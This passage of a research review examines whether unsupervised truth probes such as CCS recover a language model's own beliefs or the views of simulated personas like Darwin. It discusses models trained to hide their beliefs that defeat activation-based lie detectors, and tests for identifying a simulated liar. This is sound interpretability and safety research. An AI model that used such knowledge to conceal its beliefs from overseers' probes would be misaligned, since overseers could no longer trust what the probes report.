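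Retraining the probe for each condition can also create differences between conditions. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of a prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe retrained for each version gave truth scores from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe gave scores from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, although both were perfectly accurate when the model was speaking to an ally. Sturgeon and colleagues used their original probe for prompts and retrained probes for fine-tuned models, so their comparison of prompts with fine-tuned models is less reliable than their comparisons within each group. This objection doesn't apply to the rise after emergent misalignment, because that rise also appeared with the original probe.

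Other evidence supports the view that training changes more than prompting does. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 reasoning models that hide their beliefs and verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. When a prompt told the model to lie, lie detectors based on activations worked better on more capable models, but they did much worse on the 13 trained models. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

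### Truth or plausibility?

All of these experiments assume that a truth probe measures something close to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann, as summarised in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), object that a probe may pick up any property that correlates with truth in its training data, such as what people commonly believe. A probe that tracks plausibility can also satisfy the CCS loss, because the denial of a plausible claim is usually implausible.

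Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. Without a persona, the probe's readings were nearly the same for both kinds of falsehood, so it does not simply favour claims that educated people once believed. But the persona makes a statement about the aether more likely, so a probe for likelihood would also show a small rise.

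von Klinski and colleagues built three tests to separate truth from properties that often accompany it. In one, a scoring rule and worked examples reward wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer to the next question the likelier one. In another, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not express it. In the third, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer comes in round ones while the wrong answer follows the instruction. Each of the eight existing probes failed at least one test. The new probe passed all three.

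Likelihood alone cannot explain the reversal in the chakra conversation, because Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe to rank true answers higher even on opposite day, when false answers were usually more likely. Gemma answered only 11.8 per cent of general science questions correctly on opposite day. Likelihood also does not explain why probes on the middle layers of Mallen and colleagues' models gave the correct answer, since training had made Bob's answer the more likely output.

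It is harder to rule out that the probe tracks coherence with the conversation. Opposite day is an announced game and a story is openly fiction, so neither requires anyone to accept the false claims, but the chakra conversation presents its claims as sincere. A probe that tracked what the speakers take to be true would give the right answers on opposite day, change little after a story, and reverse after the chakra conversation. A real truth direction whose readings changed with the model's role could produce the same pattern. In either case, a search that found this direction would return the chatbot's claims about chakras as true.

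## Can the model's own view be told apart from the views of characters it simulates?

If a search returns several directions that all give consistent verdicts, one matching Darwin's view and another matching the truth, a researcher without labels has to choose between them. Collin Burns, lead author of the paper that introduced CCS, argued in December 2022 that researchers should be able to identify the truth even in a future model that knows things no human does. He expected such a model, which he called GPT-n, to represent both what a human would say and what is true, and he accepted that CCS as published might find what a human would say instead of the truth.

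His argument rests on four hypotheses:

1. GPT-n will consistently represent only a few truth-like features.
2. A method like CCS can find all of them.
3. One of them tracks whether a statement is actually true, as far as the model can tell.
4. Researchers can pick out that one without labels.

If the first three hold, very little information is missing. One bit is enough to choose between two candidates, and three are enough for eight. Burns expected one to three bits to remain and thought that even ten, enough for 1,024 candidates, would not make the problem much harder.

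### Few truth-like features, or hundreds?

Burns argued that a model will represent a feature across all kinds of text only if that feature often helps with prediction. Whether a statement is true should often help, and so should whether a typical human would believe it. Whether Bill Gates would believe it should help only when the text relates to him. On this view, Darwin's opinions would interfere with a search for truth only if the prompt brought him in.

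Robert Huben, who published a critique of the CCS paper, expected far more competing views. Language models are good at role-play, so a very capable one might represent hundreds of belief systems, such as those of a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and a superhuman liberal. These would overlap and disagree in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben accepted that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the rest, but he wanted experimental evidence.

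Farquhar and colleagues also expect many rival views, some much closer to the model's own. A highly capable agent has to simulate other agents to predict them, including agents as capable as itself. It might also simulate a near copy of itself that is wrong only about the question the researcher wants answered, because working out what would follow if it were wrong is useful for reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues think a model has room for a very large number of such agents, because it can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

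A commenter on Burns's argument pointed out that consistent directions can even outnumber features. Suppose that each fact has its own dimension, and that asserting the fact moves the activation by +1 along that dimension while denying it moves the activation by −1. Any list of +1s and −1s is then a direction that gives every fact and its denial opposite readings. With $d$ facts there are $2^d$ such directions. Three facts give eight, one of which, (1, 1, −1), accepts the first two facts and rejects the third. The commenter doubted that real models are arranged this way but expected them to store facts in groups, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject, and these groups could also combine in many ways.

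Another commenter replied that a model cannot compute that many features, because its number of parameters sets a limit. The first commenter answered that CCS looks for any direction with a low loss, whether or not the model computes anything along it. So Burns's first hypothesis could be true of the model's features, and a search could still have a huge number of directions to choose from.

More recent work on personas supports Burns less than it first seems to. In Gemma 2 27B, four components hold 70 per cent of the variance between roles, but a space with few dimensions can contain many characters. Just ten distinguishable positions along each of the four components would give 10,000 combinations. The components also reveal little about opinions, because Lu and colleagues averaged each role over answers to hundreds of questions. Darwin and a naturalist of his day who rejected natural selection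 could have almost the same role vector and still disagree about the origin of species.

Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin suggest a stronger structure in *Where is the Mind?*, in which persona space has a few stable regions that models tend to settle into and are slow to leave. They see partial evidence for three: the assistant, a malicious persona, and a character that claims to be conscious. They regard Darwin as a shallow role that a model can play without leaving the assistant's region. Part of their evidence for a single malicious region is that misalignment directions from different datasets are similar, but Li and colleagues found that this similarity depends heavily on the datasets having the same format.

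Even if there are only three such regions, shallow roles can still compete with truth. Sturgeon and colleagues found a separate direction for what a character would endorse in models whose truth readings had barely changed. The number of characters a model could play also matters less for a search than how many of them have opinions that stand out on the questions used. A prompt that mentions nobody may bring in few such characters, as Burns expected, but political leaning stood out on the PolitiFact statements without any character in the prompt.

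### Could a search list them all?

Burns suggested repeating the search, each time looking for a low-loss probe whose output is uncorrelated with those of the probes already found. The toy case with Darwin shows how this could work. There, the stance feature separated paired answers 1.5 times as widely as truth did, and the top principal component always gave Darwin's answer. The second component is $0.89u - 0.46v$, and the difference between two paired activations has a projection onto it of

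$$0.89\,t - 0.70\,s$$

where $t$ is the true answer and $s$ is Darwin's, each coded as +1 or −1. The size of the projection is about 0.2 when Darwin is right and 1.6 when he is wrong, and its sign always matches the true answer. The second component therefore answers every question correctly. In real activations, noise would make it less reliable on the questions Darwin gets right, where the projection is close to zero.

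The result depends on which quantities have to be uncorrelated. PCA makes the projections uncorrelated, and these vary in size. But the true answers and Darwin's answers agree on 80 per cent of the questions, so as yes-or-no verdicts they have a correlation of 0.6. A search that required uncorrelated verdicts would rule out the true answers once it had found Darwin's. Repeated CCS could have this problem, because CCS pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, which makes them behave much like verdicts.

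A researcher also needs to know when the list of features is complete. Farquhar and colleagues expect some features to appear only under particular prompts and see no guarantee that the model's own knowledge appears under every prompt. Canavan and colleagues combined many components to avoid having to choose one, but this only occasionally improved results.

### Does the model have a view of its own?

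For the third hypothesis, Burns imagined giving GPT-n a list of very hard questions, each followed by a correct answer that no human knows. He expected the model to answer new questions correctly, because correct answers would be the most likely continuation. To do that, it would have to track that the earlier answers were true. He put the probability that GPT-n will represent truth in this way, or that researchers can easily change it so that it does, at about 75 to 80 per cent. Most of that probability came from the possibility that researchers can easily change the model, for instance with a prompt suggesting that the text might come from a truthful, superhuman speaker.

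A base model, which is trained only to predict text, may have no view of its own. *Where is the Mind?* describes an influential account in which such a model is a simulator that can produce many characters without being any of them. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related account in which later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant, which has its own goals, beliefs and values. If these accounts are right, a search for the model's own view might have nothing to find in a base model, and in a chatbot it might find the view of the assistant, which is also a character.

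The usual reply is that predicting text well requires keeping track of the world as well as the speakers. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether and found almost none. A model that relied on what Darwin believed about physics would predict the wrong result for their paper and for many later ones. However, a commenter suggested that a model might do just as well by learning the worldview of the most accurate authors, in which case a search would pick up those authors' mistakes too. Burns agreed that this probably happens by default in many settings, but thought that the truth itself improves prediction in some.

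Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model offers limited support for the reply. It takes a subject and its attribute as input, then predicts the attribute of a second subject. When the first pair is true, its contributions to the activation partly cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. Rescaling that vector then makes the model's prediction more confident. This kind of truth direction can emerge even when every training sequence is true, so a model can learn one without seeing liars. But a pair counts as true in this experiment if it matches the associations in the training data. If all of those sequences had contained the claim that light travels through the aether, the same mechanism would have treated it as true.

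The model might also contain knowledge about something without representing whether a sentence about it is true. Burns compared this to MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level but whose concepts have no connection to language. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2021 report that set out the problem of eliciting a model's hidden knowledge, considered this possibility the most serious worry about Burns's proposal, especially for models that no longer learn mainly from human text.

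Experiments on current models give mixed evidence. Mallen and colleagues could often read the correct answer from a model's middle layers while it answered incorrectly as Bob. In models that Sturgeon and colleagues had fine-tuned to play historical figures, the truth reading for a false claim helped predict whether the model would defend it when challenged. The model defended about 7 per cent of claims whose readings were one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, but it had the same sign for 14 of the 15 characters. This suggests that the reading reflects something that also influences the model's behaviour while it is in character.

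However, the factuality direction in Gemma reversed on questions about chakras after the model had spoken as a believer in them. *Where is the Mind?* connects this with a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction that tracks how strongly a model prefers a task. In the default assistant, activation along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but it became high for phishing when the model took on a malicious persona.

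If a model reuses one direction for whichever character is speaking, Burns's first hypothesis could be true without helping him, because the only truth-like feature would give the current speaker's view. Listing every feature would not reveal another truth-like one. Researchers would have to find a prompt that makes the speaker's view match the truth, and without labels they could not check whether they had found it.

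Two small experiments by Beckmann and Butlin, both on Qwen 3 32B, give some idea of where the current speaker's character is stored. They used a conversation in which the model gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. In the first experiment, keeping the model close to the assistant whenever it was writing made almost no difference to its projection onto the Assistant Axis while it was reading the user's messages. In the second, they moved only the stored information from the model's own earlier replies towards the assistant. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a language model.

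The persona therefore seems to be active mainly while the model is writing, and to depend on what the model has already written. It is unclear whether researchers could avoid it by taking readings while the model processes a user's text, because these results are preliminary and concern one axis rather than truth. Sturgeon and colleagues' truth readings also hardly depended on whose turn a statement was in.

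### Is truth read through a persona?

Another possibility is that the truth direction is itself a kind of persona direction. No single source in the training text is right about everything. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that the model groups together sources that are usually reliable and share other features, such as a formal style. They call this group a truthful persona. On their account, the model separates truth from falsehood by predicting, in effect, whether a source from the group would make the claim.

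Joshi and colleagues tested whether the persona can be detected before the model answers. They asked Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model, questions from TruthfulQA, recorded its activations for the question alone, and trained probes to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The best layer reached an F1 score, a measure that combines two kinds of error, of about 65 per cent, which is above chance but not very accurate. The probes beat chance in all but one of the six largest question categories, so topic alone does not explain the result. But questions within a category can differ in difficulty, so the probes may have detected whether a question was easy for Alpaca instead of which kind of speaker it called for.

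Next, they fine-tuned Alpaca on either true or false answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on two ordinary question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table shows the share of answers that human raters judged truthful, including answers to a separate set of questions about misconceptions.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, unseen questions | Separate misconceptions set |
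|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Fine-tuning on false answers clearly affected results on both test sets. Fine-tuning on true answers clearly affected only TruthfulQA, since the rise from 54.2 to 59.4 per cent on the other set was well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues attribute the change across subjects to a persona that affects all of a model's answers, because a model can't learn about the climate from the fact that blood type does not affect personality. They acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model could learn this pattern without becoming more truthful in general.

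The researchers also trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation began with the name of the agent who had written it. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. In one version, agents A and B used the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time for every operator, while C and D used it at most 20 per cent of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about different operators, so there was no generally truthful group. Probes trained on half the operators could predict truthfulness on the other half in the first version, but did worse in the second.

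The true meanings were chosen at random, so nothing about the equations made one meaning better than the other. "True" meant only the meaning that A and B shared. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a group's common view and extend it to new cases, and this would work equally well if the group were Victorian physicists. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field agree on. By that standard, a model trained in the 1880s would have been truthful when it said that the aether exists.

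Under this hypothesis, a feature for whether the speaker is generally truthful would be about the same in both texts of a contrast pair, so it would mostly cancel. A feature for whether a reliable source would accept the statement would take opposite values in the two texts, so a search could find it. That feature would usually match the truth, but it would be least accurate on questions that reliable sources get wrong or have never considered, which are the questions Burns wanted a method for.

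### Choosing the right candidate

Burns proposed two ways to get the last few bits of information needed to pick out the model's own view. The first uses questions that no human can answer, such as whether a very long program contains a well-hidden flaw. On these questions, a feature for what a human would say should give a probability near 0.5, while a feature for what the model believes should give one near 0 or 1. A researcher would keep the second feature.

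A commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, so a simulated human could be confident too. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which they know people have no opinion, and the commenter agreed that this might work. Using the same questions to train the probe would create another problem, because the confidence term in the CCS loss penalises a probability of 0.5 and so would push the simulated human's uncertainty towards a definite answer. It would be safer to train the probe on ordinary questions and use the hard ones only for the test.

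The second test is for a model that also represents what a misaligned AI would say. Suppose a researcher has two features, one giving the model's belief and the other the claims of a simulated liar, but does not know which is which. The two disagree when the liar makes a false claim. Burns argued that simulating a deliberate liar requires keeping track of when it lies. The researcher could therefore train a separate probe on the activations behind each feature to predict when the two disagree. The activations that give the better predictions should belong to the liar.

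This relies on lies leaving a readable trace, but lie detectors performed poorly on Cooney's trained models, which suggests that lies do not always leave one. Burns also assumed that the simulated liar would not know about the test.

Neither test would reliably detect a character who is sincere, confident and wrong. A simulated Darwin has no lies to keep track of, and he would answer many questions about the aether without hesitation. Questions that nobody in 1882 had considered might distinguish him from the model, but not the near copy of the model that Farquhar and colleagues describe, which knows as much as the model but is sincerely mistaken about one thing.

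Another commenter suggested testing other logical rules besides negation. For example, if a feature marks "P" and "if P, then Q" as true, it should also mark "Q" as true. The model's own beliefs might do better on such tests than a character's, because keeping a fictional world consistent takes extra computation that is rarely useful. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a very capable model would have mostly coherent beliefs, because calculating coherent probabilities for many connected claims is extremely hard. If they are right, a simple character with few opinions could be more consistent than the model.

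Christiano thought rivals to truth would be a minor problem if the model represents truth simply enough. A linear probe that reads the truth is much simpler than a procedure that works out which answer would look true to a human, and he expected stricter consistency checks to rule out anything in between. He gave better than even odds that reporting the truth will remain simpler than its rivals for at least some time after models pass human level. He also pointed out that a simple enough representation of truth would make supervised methods work too, so on his view labels matter less than how simply the model represents truth.

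His argument works best against rivals that a probe would have to compute for itself, and less well against a stance the model has already computed. Sturgeon and colleagues' endorsement probe was also linear, so simplicity would not rule out such a stance.

Models may also represent truth less simply on hard questions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in small language models, a single truth axis captures less of what a full linear probe can read when the model knows fewer of the facts. Different kinds of fact also had their own axes, arranged in similar ways across fourteen models. Poulis and colleagues add that a probe may learn a task-specific feature that only correlates with truth. If these results carry over to larger models, Christiano's condition will be hardest to meet on questions near the limits of a model's knowledge.

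It may not always be necessary to choose. The commenter who counted $2^d$ directions proposed a warning score for a plan or statement $x$:

$$\text{warning}(x) = \max_{p}\ \text{consistency}(p) \quad \text{where } p(x) \neq p(\text{known good examples})$$

The score is high if any consistent probe $p$ classifies $x$ differently from examples that are obviously fine. A plan therefore gets a high score if the model believes it is dangerous, even if a simulated human would approve it. The score also produces false alarms, because it is high when only the simulated human objects. Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem implies that some perfectly consistent probe exists for any verdict, so the score is useful only if the search is limited to simple or salient probes. That limited search might miss the model's belief.

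Farquhar and four of his co-authors polled themselves on how much to expect from this line of work. They put the probability that CCS will not directly help with implementing alignment strategies above 95 per cent. For unsupervised consistency-based methods in general, they put it at 70 per cent. They listed three findings that would make them substantially more optimistic:

- a demonstration, from how the model works internally, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge
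- an unsupervised loss whose logic gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a search has found.

The separate endorsement direction is some evidence that a model can store what a character would say separately from what is true. But Sturgeon and colleagues found it in a few models, using labels for both what the character would say and what is true. In the chakra conversation, the two were not kept separate.

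### Does scale add rivals or make truth clearer?

Burns guessed that the models of 2022 might represent only what a human would say, and that more capable models would have a feature for the truth. Huben and the DeepMind researchers expected more capable models to simulate more viewpoints. Both could happen. Another researcher replied to Burns with the example of asking a model what happens if you break a mirror. A small model might say that the glass shatters, while a larger one might say seven years of bad luck. The larger model could represent the truth more clearly and also be better at predicting what people say.

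Several comparisons of models of different sizes suggest that truth does become easier to read.

| Source | Sizes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *From Directions to Cones* (2025) | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | true and false statements were less clearly separated in smaller models |
| *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) | up to 13 billion | larger models in the same family gave better results |
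| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) | up to 70 billion | consistent truth directions appeared only in the more capable models |

The last paper describes its evidence as preliminary. Larger models also store more facts, so a method that reads truth from their activations can become more accurate even if the truth direction is no clearer. This could also explain why Sadiekh and colleagues found that more layers separated harmful statements from safe ones in larger models.

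Lampinen and colleagues found that truth readings reversed more strongly in larger versions of Gemma 3, which is the strongest evidence that scale can also make the problem worse. This comparison is within one model family, but it shows that a character's view had more effect on the reading in larger models, not that there were more characters. Open Character Training also shifted truth readings more in Llama 3.3 70B than in Qwen 3 8B, but those models differ in family as well as size.

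None of these comparisons counts how many truth-like features a model has. The largest model tested has 70 billion parameters, and the questions all have answers that people already know. The comparisons therefore give little evidence that either Burns or Huben is right about a model with far more knowledge than people have.

### Removing distractors before the search

If researchers cannot identify the right feature after a search, they might remove competing features before it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed the grouping method that Canavan and colleagues later tried on the professor data with little success. The method averages the two activations in each contrast pair, which cancels whatever reverses between the answers, and groups pairs with similar averages. It then centres and rescales the "Yes" and "No" activations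 separately within each group.

An algorithm finds the groups and determines how many there are, so researchers don't have to specify the distraction in advance. Laurito and colleagues tested the method mainly on Mistral-7B.

| Test | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | PCA | PCA with Cluster-Norm | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
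| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| True or false claims, ordinary prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| True or false claims, Professor Smith prompt | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

The method worked well against random words. When the prompt gave Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but not PCA. Even without the method, only a few of Mistral's CCS probes followed Alice's opinion, a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and the effect was weaker in the other models too. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice in three models, because ordinary CCS already gave accurate answers.

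Cluster-Norm barely changed the gap between the ordinary prompt and the professor prompt. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the method can remove a distracting feature but cannot separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

Another limit is that the method forms its groups by assuming that the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues think this holds in practice but say it needs more investigation. With film reviews, however, both texts in a pair contain the same review, so their average could well reflect whether the review is positive, which is the correct answer.

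In the toy case, if the algorithm groups the questions by Darwin's answer, $s$ is constant within each group, so centring removes his stance. The search then finds truth, though its separation falls from 1 to 0.8. If the algorithm instead groups the questions by the correct answer, centring removes truth and the search finds Darwin's stance, whose separation falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The researcher can run the method without naming the distraction, but would have to know what the groups represent to trust the result.

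A more direct remedy would be to remove persona directions before searching. Removing role vectors or trait directions should do little, because they already mostly cancel within a contrast pair, but removing a stance feature could help. In the toy case, a researcher could take the average activation difference for questions to which Darwin would say "Yes", subtract the average for questions to which he would say "No", and remove the resulting direction. The remaining difference in each pair is $0.93t - 0.56s$, which always has the same sign as the true answer.

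Sturgeon and colleagues removed the endorsement direction from models that had been through Open Character Training. This only partly closed the gap in truth readings. They used a labelled truth probe, so the result does not show what an unsupervised search would find after the removal.

To remove a stance in this way, researchers need to know the character's answers but not the true answers. They can work out Darwin's answers from his writings and those of his contemporaries, and they could do the same for a political party or a well-known school of thought. They cannot do this for a character they have not thought of.
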